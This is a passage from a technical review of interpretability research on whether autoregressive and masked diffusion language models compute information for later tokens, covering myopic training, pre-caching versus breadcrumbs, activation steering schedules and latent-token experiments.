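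All of these tests depend on finding the right features, and Jacopin selected his by the words they promote, so the tests would have missed a plan stored in another form. His last test therefore doesn't use features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied all the newline vectors, at every layer, from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newline vectors in each pair differed, so they held some information about the preceding word, but it had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

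With this many samples, the test would have detected a switching rate of about 1.4%, so it rules out a rate near Gemma-3-27B's 63% in this small model. The test doesn't show what larger models do, and Jacopin presents the finding as a limit on the Claude result rather than a refutation.

Model size alone does not explain why these results differ. Llama-3.1-70B does not use the rhyme information at the newline, whereas steering there works in Gemma2 9B, which is about an eighth as large. But within the newer Gemma-3 family, Ma and Rui found the effect only in the largest model. Steering can change a vector more than replacing it with a copied one would, which may explain some of the disagreement. Running both interventions on the same Gemma models would show how much of it comes from the method.

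## Whether autoregressive models prepare for later tokens on purpose

Here, a model prepares for a later token "on purpose" if it learned a computation in training because the computation helps with later predictions, rather than with the current one. Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B copies a rhyme sound to the line break, where the copy has no obvious use in predicting the next word, which only opens a new line. Gemma therefore seems to have computed this information to help predict the later rhyme word. When a model is about to write "an accountant", information about the noun helps it choose the article, so the model doesn't seem to have computed that information to help predict the noun.

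### Two explanations

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the two possibilities pre-caching and breadcrumbs.

In pre-caching, a model computes something at one position because later positions will use it, even though it is irrelevant to predicting the next token. In the text "The product of 17 and 6 is equal to", for example, the token after "6" is "is", and knowing the product doesn't help predict it. The model is pre-caching if it already computes 102 at "6" so that later positions can retrieve it through attention.

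Breadcrumbs are features that a model computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help it predict later ones. For example, after "The striker scored", the information that the text is about football helps the model predict "a" rather than "highly", which might follow if the text were about a test. The same information then helps it predict "goal" two words later, but the model would have computed it even if the text had ended at "a".

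A probe can't distinguish the two, because the information is there either way. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at how training puts it there.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but the gradient can be split up by treating each position as if it had its own copy. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_i$ the error in predicting the next token from there. Then

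$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{later losses}}\Big]$$

The second part exists because of attention. When the model predicts "goal" from the position of "late", it attends to the vector at "scored". If changing that vector would make "goal" more probable, the loss on "goal" pushes the parameters towards that change, even if it doesn't help predict "a". Losses on earlier predictions contribute nothing, since a later position can't affect them.

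In a passage of 64 tokens, the training gradient has 64 terms that link a position's computation to its own loss and 2,016 that link it to the loss at a later position. Wu and colleagues measured both parts throughout the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with public checkpoints. The gradient from each position's own loss was consistently larger, despite having fewer terms.

### Removing the later losses

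Myopic training drops the second part. The model still attends to earlier positions, but the gradient calculation treats their vectors as fixed numbers. A later position can learn to make better use of the vectors at "scored", but it can't change what the model computes there.

Formally, parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

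The last entry stands for the computation at the current position, and the others stand for the computations at earlier positions. A model is myopic if, with those earlier computations held fixed, no other parameters would predict the next token better. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions, while a large gap means good predictions require pre-caching.

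Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches the parameters it aims for, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which transformers don't have. In practice, researchers measure the myopia gap by comparing two trained models.

### Tasks that reward preparation

The first experiment uses an artificial task. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is on with probability $p$. It has to output

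$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the switch is off, the answer is the current number, $x_n$. If it is on, the answer is $\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i})$, a sum over the previous ten numbers. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences for each value of $p$. The losses below are divided by $p$, and on this scale a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

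| $p$ | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solve the task, while the myopic models do little or no better than always answering zero. In the ordinary models, linear probes can read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. A linear probe could not compute the sine from $x_n$, because the two have practically no linear relationship. The model computes the sines even at $p=0.01$, where nine in ten are never used.

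Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can't do well on this task without pre-caching, but this is true of their small models rather than of transformers in general. They describe a brute-force alternative that a larger network might manage, in which the second layer fetches ten raw numbers and computes all ten sines at once. Their model would have difficulty even fetching ten separate numbers, because it has two attention heads per layer and each head returns a weighted average.

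Multiplication is a more natural case. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written with the last digit first and padded with zeros. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%.

They also tried padding five-digit numbers with zeros to ten places instead of five. The token after a padding zero is usually another zero, so any work on the product at that position can only help with later tokens. The ordinary model improved with the extra padding, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

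### The gap on natural text

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and search queries. Each passage had at most 64 tokens.

| Model | What it can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | vectors trained for current and later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | vectors trained for current predictions only | 3.40 |
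| Locally myopic | vectors supplied by the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No past | nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit. Wu and colleagues interpret this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

However, 0.12 is a meaningful difference in loss for a language model. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers of several sizes on a different text collection. Going from 131 to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21. By this rough comparison, losing pre-caching raises a small model's loss by more than half the amount that nearly tripling its size would lower it.

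The gap also depends on position. The myopic model does slightly better at the start of a passage, since it uses all its capacity to predict the next token and has few earlier tokens to draw on, but it soon falls behind. Because the passages were 64 tokens long, training could not reward either model for preparing further ahead than that.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million passages of 64 tokens, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

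This is the weakest of their experiments. The models started from ordinary checkpoints, which may already have contained pre-cached features. The gap therefore partly measures how much a model loses when training stops supporting those features, and some of them may survive the fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning also differed with model size. The smallest models took about 20,000 update steps with batches of 512 passages, while the largest took about 156,000 steps with batches of 64, though at a learning rate five times lower. The trend may be real, but this set-up can't separate it from the effects of the training schedule.

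### What a small gap leaves open

A myopic model may solve the problem differently from the ordinary model. For example, it could recompute at every position something that the ordinary model computes once and stores. A small gap would then show that pre-caching is unnecessary, but the ordinary model might still do it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that the gap is the sum of two opposing effects, because the myopic model does better on current predictions and worse on later ones. Both effects could be large and nearly cancel.

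The locally myopic model can devote itself entirely to the next token because the trained ordinary model supplies the representations of earlier tokens. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model apparently gives up very little on current predictions to prepare for later ones. But this gap measures how much pre-caching worsens current predictions, not how much pre-caching occurs. A model can work on a product while predicting a padding zero without making that prediction worse, because the zero is easy to predict.

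Averaging over all text can also make pre-caching hard to detect if it matters at only a few tokens. Suppose it matters at one token in fifty, and losing it makes those tokens twenty times less probable. The loss at each of them rises by $\ln 20\approx3$, but the average rises by only 0.06, half the gap in GPT-2. Rhyme words are much rarer than one in fifty in web text, so a model could depend entirely on pre-caching for couplets without any visible effect on the average. Wu and colleagues break the gap down by position but not by kind of token.

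*distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from one of the study's authors to the concern that the comparison is unfair to the myopic model, which might need longer training. The author argued that any such handicap should only hurt the myopic model, so it strengthens the finding that GPT-2 does little pre-caching. In the artificial task, the myopic model's loss had stayed flat for the whole run, which made a late improvement unlikely. The reply supports the claim that the gap is small for GPT-2, but too little training could also explain the growing gap reported for Pythia.

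### Features that spread through shared parameters

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs don't cover every case. Because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a feature learned for one position can also appear at others where it has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They divide the gradient into three parts relative to the vector at a given layer and position. The direct part runs through the vector to the next-token prediction, the pre-cached part runs through it to later predictions, and the shared part bypasses the vector.

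Researchers tested this on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it and located the features that represent each square of the board. Then they repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the features towards their final values. For squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached influence and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared influence. Most of the information with no immediate use therefore seems to have come from shared parameters.

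Myopic training does not prevent circuit sharing, so the myopic GPT-2 may still compute features at one position that are useful only at later ones, even though no later loss trained it to compute them at the earlier position. Its good performance is therefore not evidence for breadcrumbs alone.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but their procedure is stricter than that of Wu and colleagues. As they describe it, it also prevents later losses from training the weights through which attention reads earlier vectors. Part of the 0.76 gap may therefore arise because the myopic model never properly learned to use earlier vectors. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well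 on both kinds of model, so basic syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, retraining was too expensive. Instead, the researchers removed one SAE feature at a time at position $i$ and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on everything after it:

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ measures how much the predicted probabilities for token $j$ change. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by a total of 0.10, then $Q=5$. Features related to code and other formal text were over-represented at both extremes of $Q$. This supports the suspicion that averaging over all text hides pre-caching in particular kinds of text.

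Next, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less than those with a low $Q$, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is reasonable evidence about what simple probes detect in general text, where Ma and Rui's probes also lost the signal within eight tokens. It is weaker evidence about pre-caching, because what a model stores for later need not resemble a token. In the artificial task, the model stores a sine, an intermediate result that a map trained to output words would not use.

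### Giving the two jobs separate positions

If the same vector has to predict the next token and store information for later ones, the two jobs may interfere. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting a special marker after every token and having the model predict the next token from the marker's position. Later positions can always attend to the vectors at the real tokens, but they can attend to the markers only within a window of 64. Training therefore shapes the token vectors mostly for later use and the marker vectors mostly for the next prediction.

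The extra position also gives the model more computation, so the researchers built a control in which the marker both predicts the next token and remains available after the window, when the token vectors no longer are.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Extra position, jobs combined | Extra position, jobs separated | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
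| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

Monea and colleagues emphasise that the advantage over the ordinary model grows with scale, from 0.042 to 0.068, but according to their own control, the growth comes from the extra position. The gain from separating the jobs is about 0.02 at every size, so these results don't support the idea that the conflict harms larger models more. Wu and colleagues' locally myopic model also gained 0.02. The two experiments measure different things on different text, but both suggest that preparing for later tokens does make a model slightly worse at predicting the next one.

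### Models trained to predict several tokens

Some developers train autoregressive models to predict several coming tokens from each position, so that each position's own loss includes later tokens. *SEED* (2026), a paper on faster generation, says this forces the vector to hold information about tokens beyond the next one, which encourages the model to plan ahead. If a later token can be decoded from such a model, pre-caching isn't needed to explain it, because the gradient from the position's own loss directly trains the model to predict that token.

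These models are still useful as a comparison, since they show what ordinary training leaves out. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with several objectives. In their own method, a small add-on network uses the last-layer vector to predict the model's middle-layer vectors up to several positions ahead. Linear probes generally recovered later tokens better from the multi-token models than from the ordinary one, but the next token became harder to predict. The researchers express the exchange as an anticipation cost:

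$$\text{anticipation cost}=\frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}$$

They report that their best variant has a penalty two orders of magnitude smaller than that of some rival methods. That ratio is sensitive to small fluctuations because the variant's next-token loss is almost the same as the ordinary model's, so the difference being divided is close to zero. There is better evidence that a trade-off exists, since all three methods that predict the later tokens themselves did worse than ordinary training on general text.

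The extra information can help. In Countdown, a number puzzle that requires a series of equations to reach a target, the ordinary model solved 46.4% of problems with unseen targets, while one version of LightMTP with a four-token horizon solved 55.5%.

So at this size, ordinary training does not make models store all the information about later tokens that would help them. This is more consistent with modest pre-caching than with extensive planning. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), however, claims that ordinary models hold large amounts of information about later tokens. It extracts that information by adding mask tokens and training the model to fill them in, an approach it places between autoregressive and diffusion generation.

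### The counterpart in a diffusion model

The same split applies to masked diffusion, with one important change. For a text with masking rate $t$ and masked positions $M$, the gradient through position $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}=\frac1t\Big[\underbrace{\mathbf{1}[i\in M]\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own token, if masked}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in M,\;j\neq i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{other masked tokens}}\Big]$$

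The first term already rewards the model for encoding information about a masked token at that token's position, so pre-caching isn't needed to explain that information or a sports feature that helps predict the token. The counterpart of pre-caching in a masked model would be computing something at one masked position only because it helps predict the token at another.

The first term is zero at a visible word, so anything the model learns to compute there must help predict the masked positions, apart from features that arise through shared parameters. In this respect, reactive encoding is closer to pre-caching than anticipatory encoding is, although the names suggest the opposite. Dream is an exception because its predictions are shifted.

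A diffusion version of myopic training could not block every gradient between positions, because the visible words would then have no training signal. Blocking only the gradients between masked positions would show how much the model gains from computing things at one masked position for use at another. Researchers have this role in mind when they call masked positions latent tokens.

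## Whether activity at masked positions shapes the text

A sports feature can be active at a masked position without affecting the finished text. If it does affect the text, it could do so in two ways. In "The striker scored □ □ goal", the vector at position 5 helps determine the word the model writes there. Attention can also carry information from that vector to position 4 and may influence the word written there, and only this second route resembles pre-caching.

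### Separating the direct and indirect effects

Zhou and colleagues separate the two routes mathematically for steering. Let $g$ be a classifier's score for the finished text, such as the probability that it is about sports. At denoising step $t$, steering adds $\alpha_t u$ to the vector at every position, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha_t$ is the strength. The gain $s_t$ is the rate at which $g$ rises with $\alpha_t$.

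The score depends only on the tokens, and the token $x_q$ at position $q$ can depend on the vector $v_p$ at any position $p$. The chain rule therefore gives one term for each pair of positions:

$$s_t=\sum_q\sum_p\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_q}\,\frac{\partial x_q}{\partial v_p}\,u$$

The terms with $p=q$ make up the direct effect, and all the others make up the indirect effect:

$$s_t=\underbrace{\sum_{q\in M_t}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_q}\,\frac{\partial x_q}{\partial v_q}\,u}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_q\sum_{p\neq q}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_q}\,\frac{\partial x_q}{\partial v_p}\,u}_{\text{indirect}}$$

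The direct sum covers only the masked positions $M_t$. A visible token is already fixed, so changing the vector at its position can't change it. Steering at a visible word can still affect the text, but only indirectly. (Tokens are discrete, so the derivatives only make sense as changes in the probability of each token.)

Steering has a narrower direct effect than the formula suggests. Suppose a step fills position 5 and leaves position 4 blank. The model then discards the vector at position 4, because only tokens pass from one step to the next. Steering at position 4 can affect that step only if position 5 attends to it. Unless the software reuses old vectors, the direct effect comes only from the positions that the model fills in the current step. LLaDA takes 64 steps to write 64 tokens, so it fills about one position per step.

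The indirect effect also has a delayed part. If steering makes the model write "striker" at position 2, that word is visible in every later step and makes "goal" more likely at position 6. This counts as indirect under the formula because a change at one position has altered the token at another. In the early steps, when most of the text is not yet written, the delayed part could be most of the gain.

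Zhou and colleagues assume that the direct effect dominates. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, and they cite the masked fraction as support, arguing that features active at masked positions are well placed to influence the tokens that appear there. But activity at masked positions is compatible with either route, and the masked fraction shows where features are active without steering, while the formula concerns the effect of adding the same vector at every position.

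They also hold fixed the order in which blanks are filled, although steering could change which blank LLaDA or Dream fills next as well as the word it writes there. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses this order to control generation. It lets a steered model make provisional predictions, then intervenes in which of them become final.

### When attributes emerge

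To decide when to steer, Zhou and colleagues measured how the average activation of an attribute's features changes over a run. They call this change emergence. An attribute reaches 50% emergence when its features have completed half of their total change. The researchers also divided each run into eight equal blocks and calculated each block's share of the total rise, counting any decrease as zero.

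In MDLM's deepest measured layer, topic reaches 50% emergence at step 22 of 1,024 (2% of the run), and sentiment at step 232 (23%). According to the abstract, topic "commits" within the first 2%, but only half of the rise has happened by then. The first block, which covers an eighth of the run, contains 71% of topic emergence in MDLM and 75% in SEDD.

The larger models do not follow the same order. In LLaDA's deepest layer, about 72% of sentiment emergence occurs in the first block, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all emergence occurs in the last two blocks, for every attribute and layer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Dream's autoregressive starting point. They may be right, but Dream differs from the other models in several other ways.

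The timing also doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. By step 22, MDLM has written about 2% of the words. If one of them is "striker", attention can carry this information to the blanks and activate the sports features there. Those features may then help the model write more sports words. But the model could also predict "goal" at one blank directly from "striker", without using the features at the other blanks. The average activation would rise early in both cases.

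### A steering schedule built on the timing

Most earlier methods steer a diffusion model with the same strength at every step. Zhou and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on steps where the attribute has already emerged or has not yet begun to. Their adaptive method sets the strength in each block in proportion to the emergence there. If $f_b$ is the share of emergence in block $b$, the weight is

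$$w_b=\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'}f_{b'}}$$

The block with the most emergence gets a weight of 1. For topic in MDLM, this is the first block, with a share of 0.71. A later block with a share of 0.10 would get a weight of $0.10/0.71\approx0.14$.

At each step, the method shifts each of the 20 selected features by the difference between its average activations in the two classes, such as sports and business, multiplied by the weight and an overall strength. The SAE's decoder turns the result into a vector, which the method adds to the residual stream. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.

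A simplified calculation supports the idea. Suppose steering in step $t$ gains $s_t\alpha_t$ in the attribute score and does damage of $\tfrac12c_t\alpha_t^2$, measured by how far the output probabilities move. For a fixed total amount of damage, the best strength is proportional to $s_t/c_t$. The squared ratio between the largest possible gain and the gain from uniform steering is then

$$\rho^2=\frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2}$$

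If steering does the same damage in all eight blocks but works in only one of them, then $\rho^2=8$, and the best schedule gains about 2.8 times as much as uniform steering for the same total damage. If steering instead works equally well in every block, then $\rho^2=1$ and the schedule makes no difference.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't observe $s_t$ or $c_t$ directly, so they used emergence as a stand-in. They tested one prediction of the calculation, that attributes with more concentrated emergence benefit more from the adaptive schedule. The three attributes ranked exactly as predicted in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, but only partly so in Dream. A random ranking of three attributes would match perfectly one time in six, so no single model's result is convincing, but the combined result is unlikely to be due to chance ($p\approx0.007$).

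### How well the schedule works

The researchers steered all four models towards one, two or three attributes at once, which gives seven conditions per model. They measured control by a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute. They measured quality by perplexity (how improbable another language model, Qwen2-7B, finds the text) except in LLaDA, where heavily steered text was repetitive and had misleadingly low perplexity. There they used fluency ratings from a language model, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for steering a single attribute, at the best setting for each method:

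| Model | Confidence, uniform | Confidence, adaptive | Quality measure | No steering | Uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | perplexity (lower is better) | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | perplexity (lower is better) | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | fluency (higher is better) | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | perplexity (lower is better) | 8.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 |

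In MDLM and Dream, the adaptive schedule keeps nearly all the control and harms text quality much less. With this schedule, confidence is about nine percentage points lower in SEDD and about ten lower in LLaDA, so part of the gain in quality may come from weaker steering.

Adaptive steering produced better quality than uniform steering in 82.2% of comparisons at matched confidence. This is the fairest of the published comparisons because both methods achieve the same control. Another 28 tests compared methods at their best settings, without matching them for control. Adaptive steering had significantly better quality than the second-best SAE method in 22 of these tests and was better, but not significantly, in two more. The other four all involved Dream.

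The researchers also report that adaptive steering had equal or better quality in 97.5% of comparisons at the same overall strength. This result is much less informative, because adaptive steering adds less to the activations and should therefore do less damage. For topic in MDLM, the adaptive weights average about 0.18 over the eight blocks, so the method adds less than a fifth as much in total as non-adaptive steering would.

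At matched quality, adaptive steering had the higher classifier confidence in 46.7% of comparisons. A method with a better trade-off between quality and control should win most of these comparisons as well. The result may arise because classifier confidence levels off at high steering strength, where the methods differ so little that either can come out ahead. Even so, the benefit is clearer for quality than for control.

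### When to steer and where to steer

The adaptive schedule varies the strength of steering from step to step but applies the same shift at every position, masked or visible. The results therefore support claims about when an intervention works best, but not about which positions carry information about the coming text.

MDLM's topic result comes closest to showing that activity at masked positions shapes the text. At least 98% of positions are masked during the steps in which half of topic emergence takes place, so steering every position then is almost the same as steering only the masked ones. Changing the activity at masked positions early in a run can therefore change what the text is about.

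Even there, it is unclear how the steering affects the text. It also acts on the few positions that the model is about to fill, where it directly makes sports words more likely. Once those words are visible, they can influence the rest of the text. After the first block, steering for topic runs at no more than 41% of full strength, yet the model still has seven eighths of its words to write. If most of those words fit the topic, many probably do so because of the words already written. That would be a large indirect effect, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues assume, and it wouldn't require the masked positions to contain a plan.

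A more direct test would divide the positions into three groups: those the model fills in the current step, those it leaves blank, and those that already hold visible words. Researchers could then steer one group at a time with the same total strength. If steering the positions the model left blank changed the text, their activity must have reached other positions through attention.

Steering also adds activity that the model didn't produce. To find out whether the model uses its own sports features at masked positions, researchers would have to suppress them there and check whether the text is still about sports.

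The direction used for steering need not come from masked positions either. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extracts it from a single pass over the prompt, with nothing masked, using the vectors at structural tokens just before and after the user's text. Successful steering with such a direction would provide little evidence about what masked positions normally encode.

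### What DLM-Scope compared

Wang and colleagues define two versions of steering in DLM-Scope that could help show where to steer. One adds a feature's direction at all positions, and the other adds it only at positions that are still masked. However, they used the first version only on Dream and the second only on LLaDA, so the study does not compare them.

Their steering score adds the rise in a concept's presence in the text to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. The scores for some of the deeper layers are:

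| Model and layer | Positions steered | Features from the SAE trained on masked positions | Features from the SAE trained on visible positions | Related autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, layer 23 | all | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Dream, layer 27 | all | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.02 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| LLaDA, layer 26 | masked only | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 (LLaMA-3-8B) |

The two SAE columns differ in where the researchers found the features, not in where they steered with them. Features from masked positions worked better at Dream's layer 23, and features from visible positions worked better at layer 27, so neither source is clearly better. Steering only the masked positions did work in LLaDA, but those positions again include the ones the model is about to fill, so the direct effect alone could explain the result.

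Wang and colleagues also tried steering only the 5, 10 or 15 positions with the highest activation in Dream. Their example uses one story opening and a feature for audio equipment. With 5 positions steered, the model wrote about tuning the audio, and with 15 it also mentioned surround sound, channels and speakers. They report no scores for this comparison. The method also chooses the positions again at each of 30 steps, so even the 5-position version could have steered every position in a 30-token text at some point. Wang and colleagues note that attention can spread the effects across the whole sequence.

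### Blanks that help fill other blanks

The clearest evidence for the indirect effect comes from *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (February 2026). A latent token here is a masked position that takes part in the computation but does not receive a token in the current step. A diffusion model predicts a token there but discards the prediction. The researchers asked whether this discarded computation helps the model fill the position that does receive a token.

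In the first experiment, they blocked attention between masked positions, so each one could attend only to itself and to the visible tokens. They trained small models of both kinds (6 to 22 million parameters) on Sudoku, Zebra logic puzzles, and the arithmetic game Countdown. All models filled one position per step, either in random order or by taking the most confident prediction among eight candidates.

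| Order of filling | Attention between blanks | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | yes | 12.1% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Random | no | 4.1% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Most confident | yes | 80.2% | 96.9% | 27.3% |
| Most confident | no | 68.1% | 71.5% | 18.4% |

Accuracy falls on every task when blanks can't attend to one another. Sudoku shows why this might happen. The right digit for one empty cell often depends on which digits are still possible in another. If the vector at the second cell encodes those possibilities, attention can carry them to the first. Without attention between blanks, the model has to work out each cell from the visible digits alone.

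These models were trained separately, so they may differ in other ways too. The second experiment avoids this problem by changing the number of latent tokens in a single trained model. In this model, masked positions are ordered in a queue, and the only masked positions each one can attend to are those ahead of it. The queue order doesn't affect where the positions are in the text. The next position to be filled is normally at the front, so it can't attend to any other masked positions. Moving two masked positions ahead of it lets it use two latent tokens.

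The extra blanks contain no new information about the text, so any gain must come from what the model computes at those positions and passes on through attention.

Accuracy rose with the number of latent tokens in most settings. With the most-confident order, this number is a minimum, because some of the eight candidates can also attend to others. The exception was a model trained on Sudoku puzzles, which showed no strong trend. On the same puzzles, a model trained to generate complete Sudoku boards did improve with more latent tokens. The researchers suspect that the training data explains the difference but leave the question open.

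The effect also appears outside puzzles. In the same test on an existing model trained on OpenWebText, the perplexity of the model's output fell from about 48 to 40 as the number of latent tokens increased, compared with 36.5 for a standard diffusion model. The model's weights again stayed the same. Lower perplexity can also mean more repetitive text, so this is weaker evidence than results on puzzles with a right answer.

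### Extra computation and extra training

Latent tokens could help for two reasons. They give the model more positions at which to compute, and in training each has its own token to predict, so the model learns more from each example. To separate these effects, the researchers switched to models that write from left to right but have a row of masked positions after the visible text. These models predict all the masked tokens and keep only the next one.

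On complete Sudoku boards, this raised accuracy from 27.4% for an ordinary autoregressive model to 78.3%. Accuracy also rose from 5.5% to 53.6% on Sudoku puzzles, from 54.7% to 68.8% on Zebra, and from 2.6% to 8.6% on Countdown. The new model also has bidirectional attention, and each position predicts its own token instead of the next one, so the gains can't be attributed to latent tokens alone.

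The decisive comparison used larger Sudoku boards with 36 rows and columns. The researchers varied the number of masked positions and trained two versions. One was trained to predict the token at every masked position, while the other was trained to predict only the token at the next position, with the rest available only for computation.

| Version | Extra computation | Own prediction task for the extra positions | Result as positions increase |
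|---|---|---|---|
| Several tokens | yes | yes | boards improve, approaching standard diffusion at 128 positions |
| Next token only | yes | no | boards get worse |

So extra positions help when the model has also learned to predict the tokens that belong there, but not by themselves. The comparison doesn't show that the extra training alone would be insufficient, because the first version always had the extra positions when it generated boards. The queue experiment partly addresses this, since the training stayed the same and the model usually did worse with fewer latent tokens.

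The failure of the next-token version is also evidence about pre-caching. Unless the researchers blocked the gradient, the loss at the next position reaches the extra positions through attention, although the researchers describe them as receiving no gradient. Training then rewards the extra positions only for helping another position, and this did not make them useful. The positions that helped were those with tokens of their own to predict. Useful information at a blank may therefore be largely a by-product of predicting that blank's own token, much like breadcrumbs in an autoregressive model.

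The next-token version also learned from only one prediction per example, instead of up to 128. Giving it proportionally more examples would show whether it could learn to use the space.

### When extra blanks do harm

In a different test, adding masked positions made predictions worse. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, gave LLaDA and Dream prompts with 50 worked examples, followed by a question with a one-token answer. Ten of the examples showed the rule needed to answer the question, such as choosing the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade". The other 40 followed an unrelated rule about numbers.

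The model's answer went in the first masked position after the question. The researchers added different numbers of masks after that position, ran the model for one step and scored only the answer. As a control, they replaced the extra masks with a row of dots.

| Model | Largest fall in accuracy with extra masks | Largest fall with extra dots |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 23 points | 3 points |
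| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 27 points | 10 points |
| Dream, base | 6 points | similar to masks |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 8 points | similar to masks |

In LLaDA, most of the harm comes from the mask symbol itself, since a row of any repeated symbol would also have drawn attention away from the examples. The harm generally grew with the number of distractors. It largely disappeared when the model filled the blanks over 40 steps, especially when it started with its most confident predictions.

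Dream was much less affected. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that it relies less on masks because it began as an autoregressive model. However, on a measure of how strongly each input token influences the answer, the extra masks averaged 0.282 in Dream's base model and 0.234 in LLaDA's, compared with 0.005 for ordinary tokens in both. Dream's answers are therefore also sensitive to the masks, although its accuracy barely falls.

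These results make it harder to assume that the indirect effect is small. In LLaDA, changing only the number of masks whose predictions went unused lowered accuracy at another position by more than 20 percentage points. The test varied the number of masks, not the activity of sports or sentiment features, so it doesn't measure the indirect effect of steering. But it shows that masked positions can strongly influence each other in one of the models to which Zhou and colleagues apply their assumption.

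The findings on latent tokens and distracting masks are compatible. Both show that a masked position can affect the prediction at another, though they differ on whether this helps. In Sudoku, every blank stands for a cell whose digit limits what other cells can hold. In the test with worked examples, the extra blanks come after the answer, and nothing that might fill them would help the model find the rule, so computation on them can only add noise.

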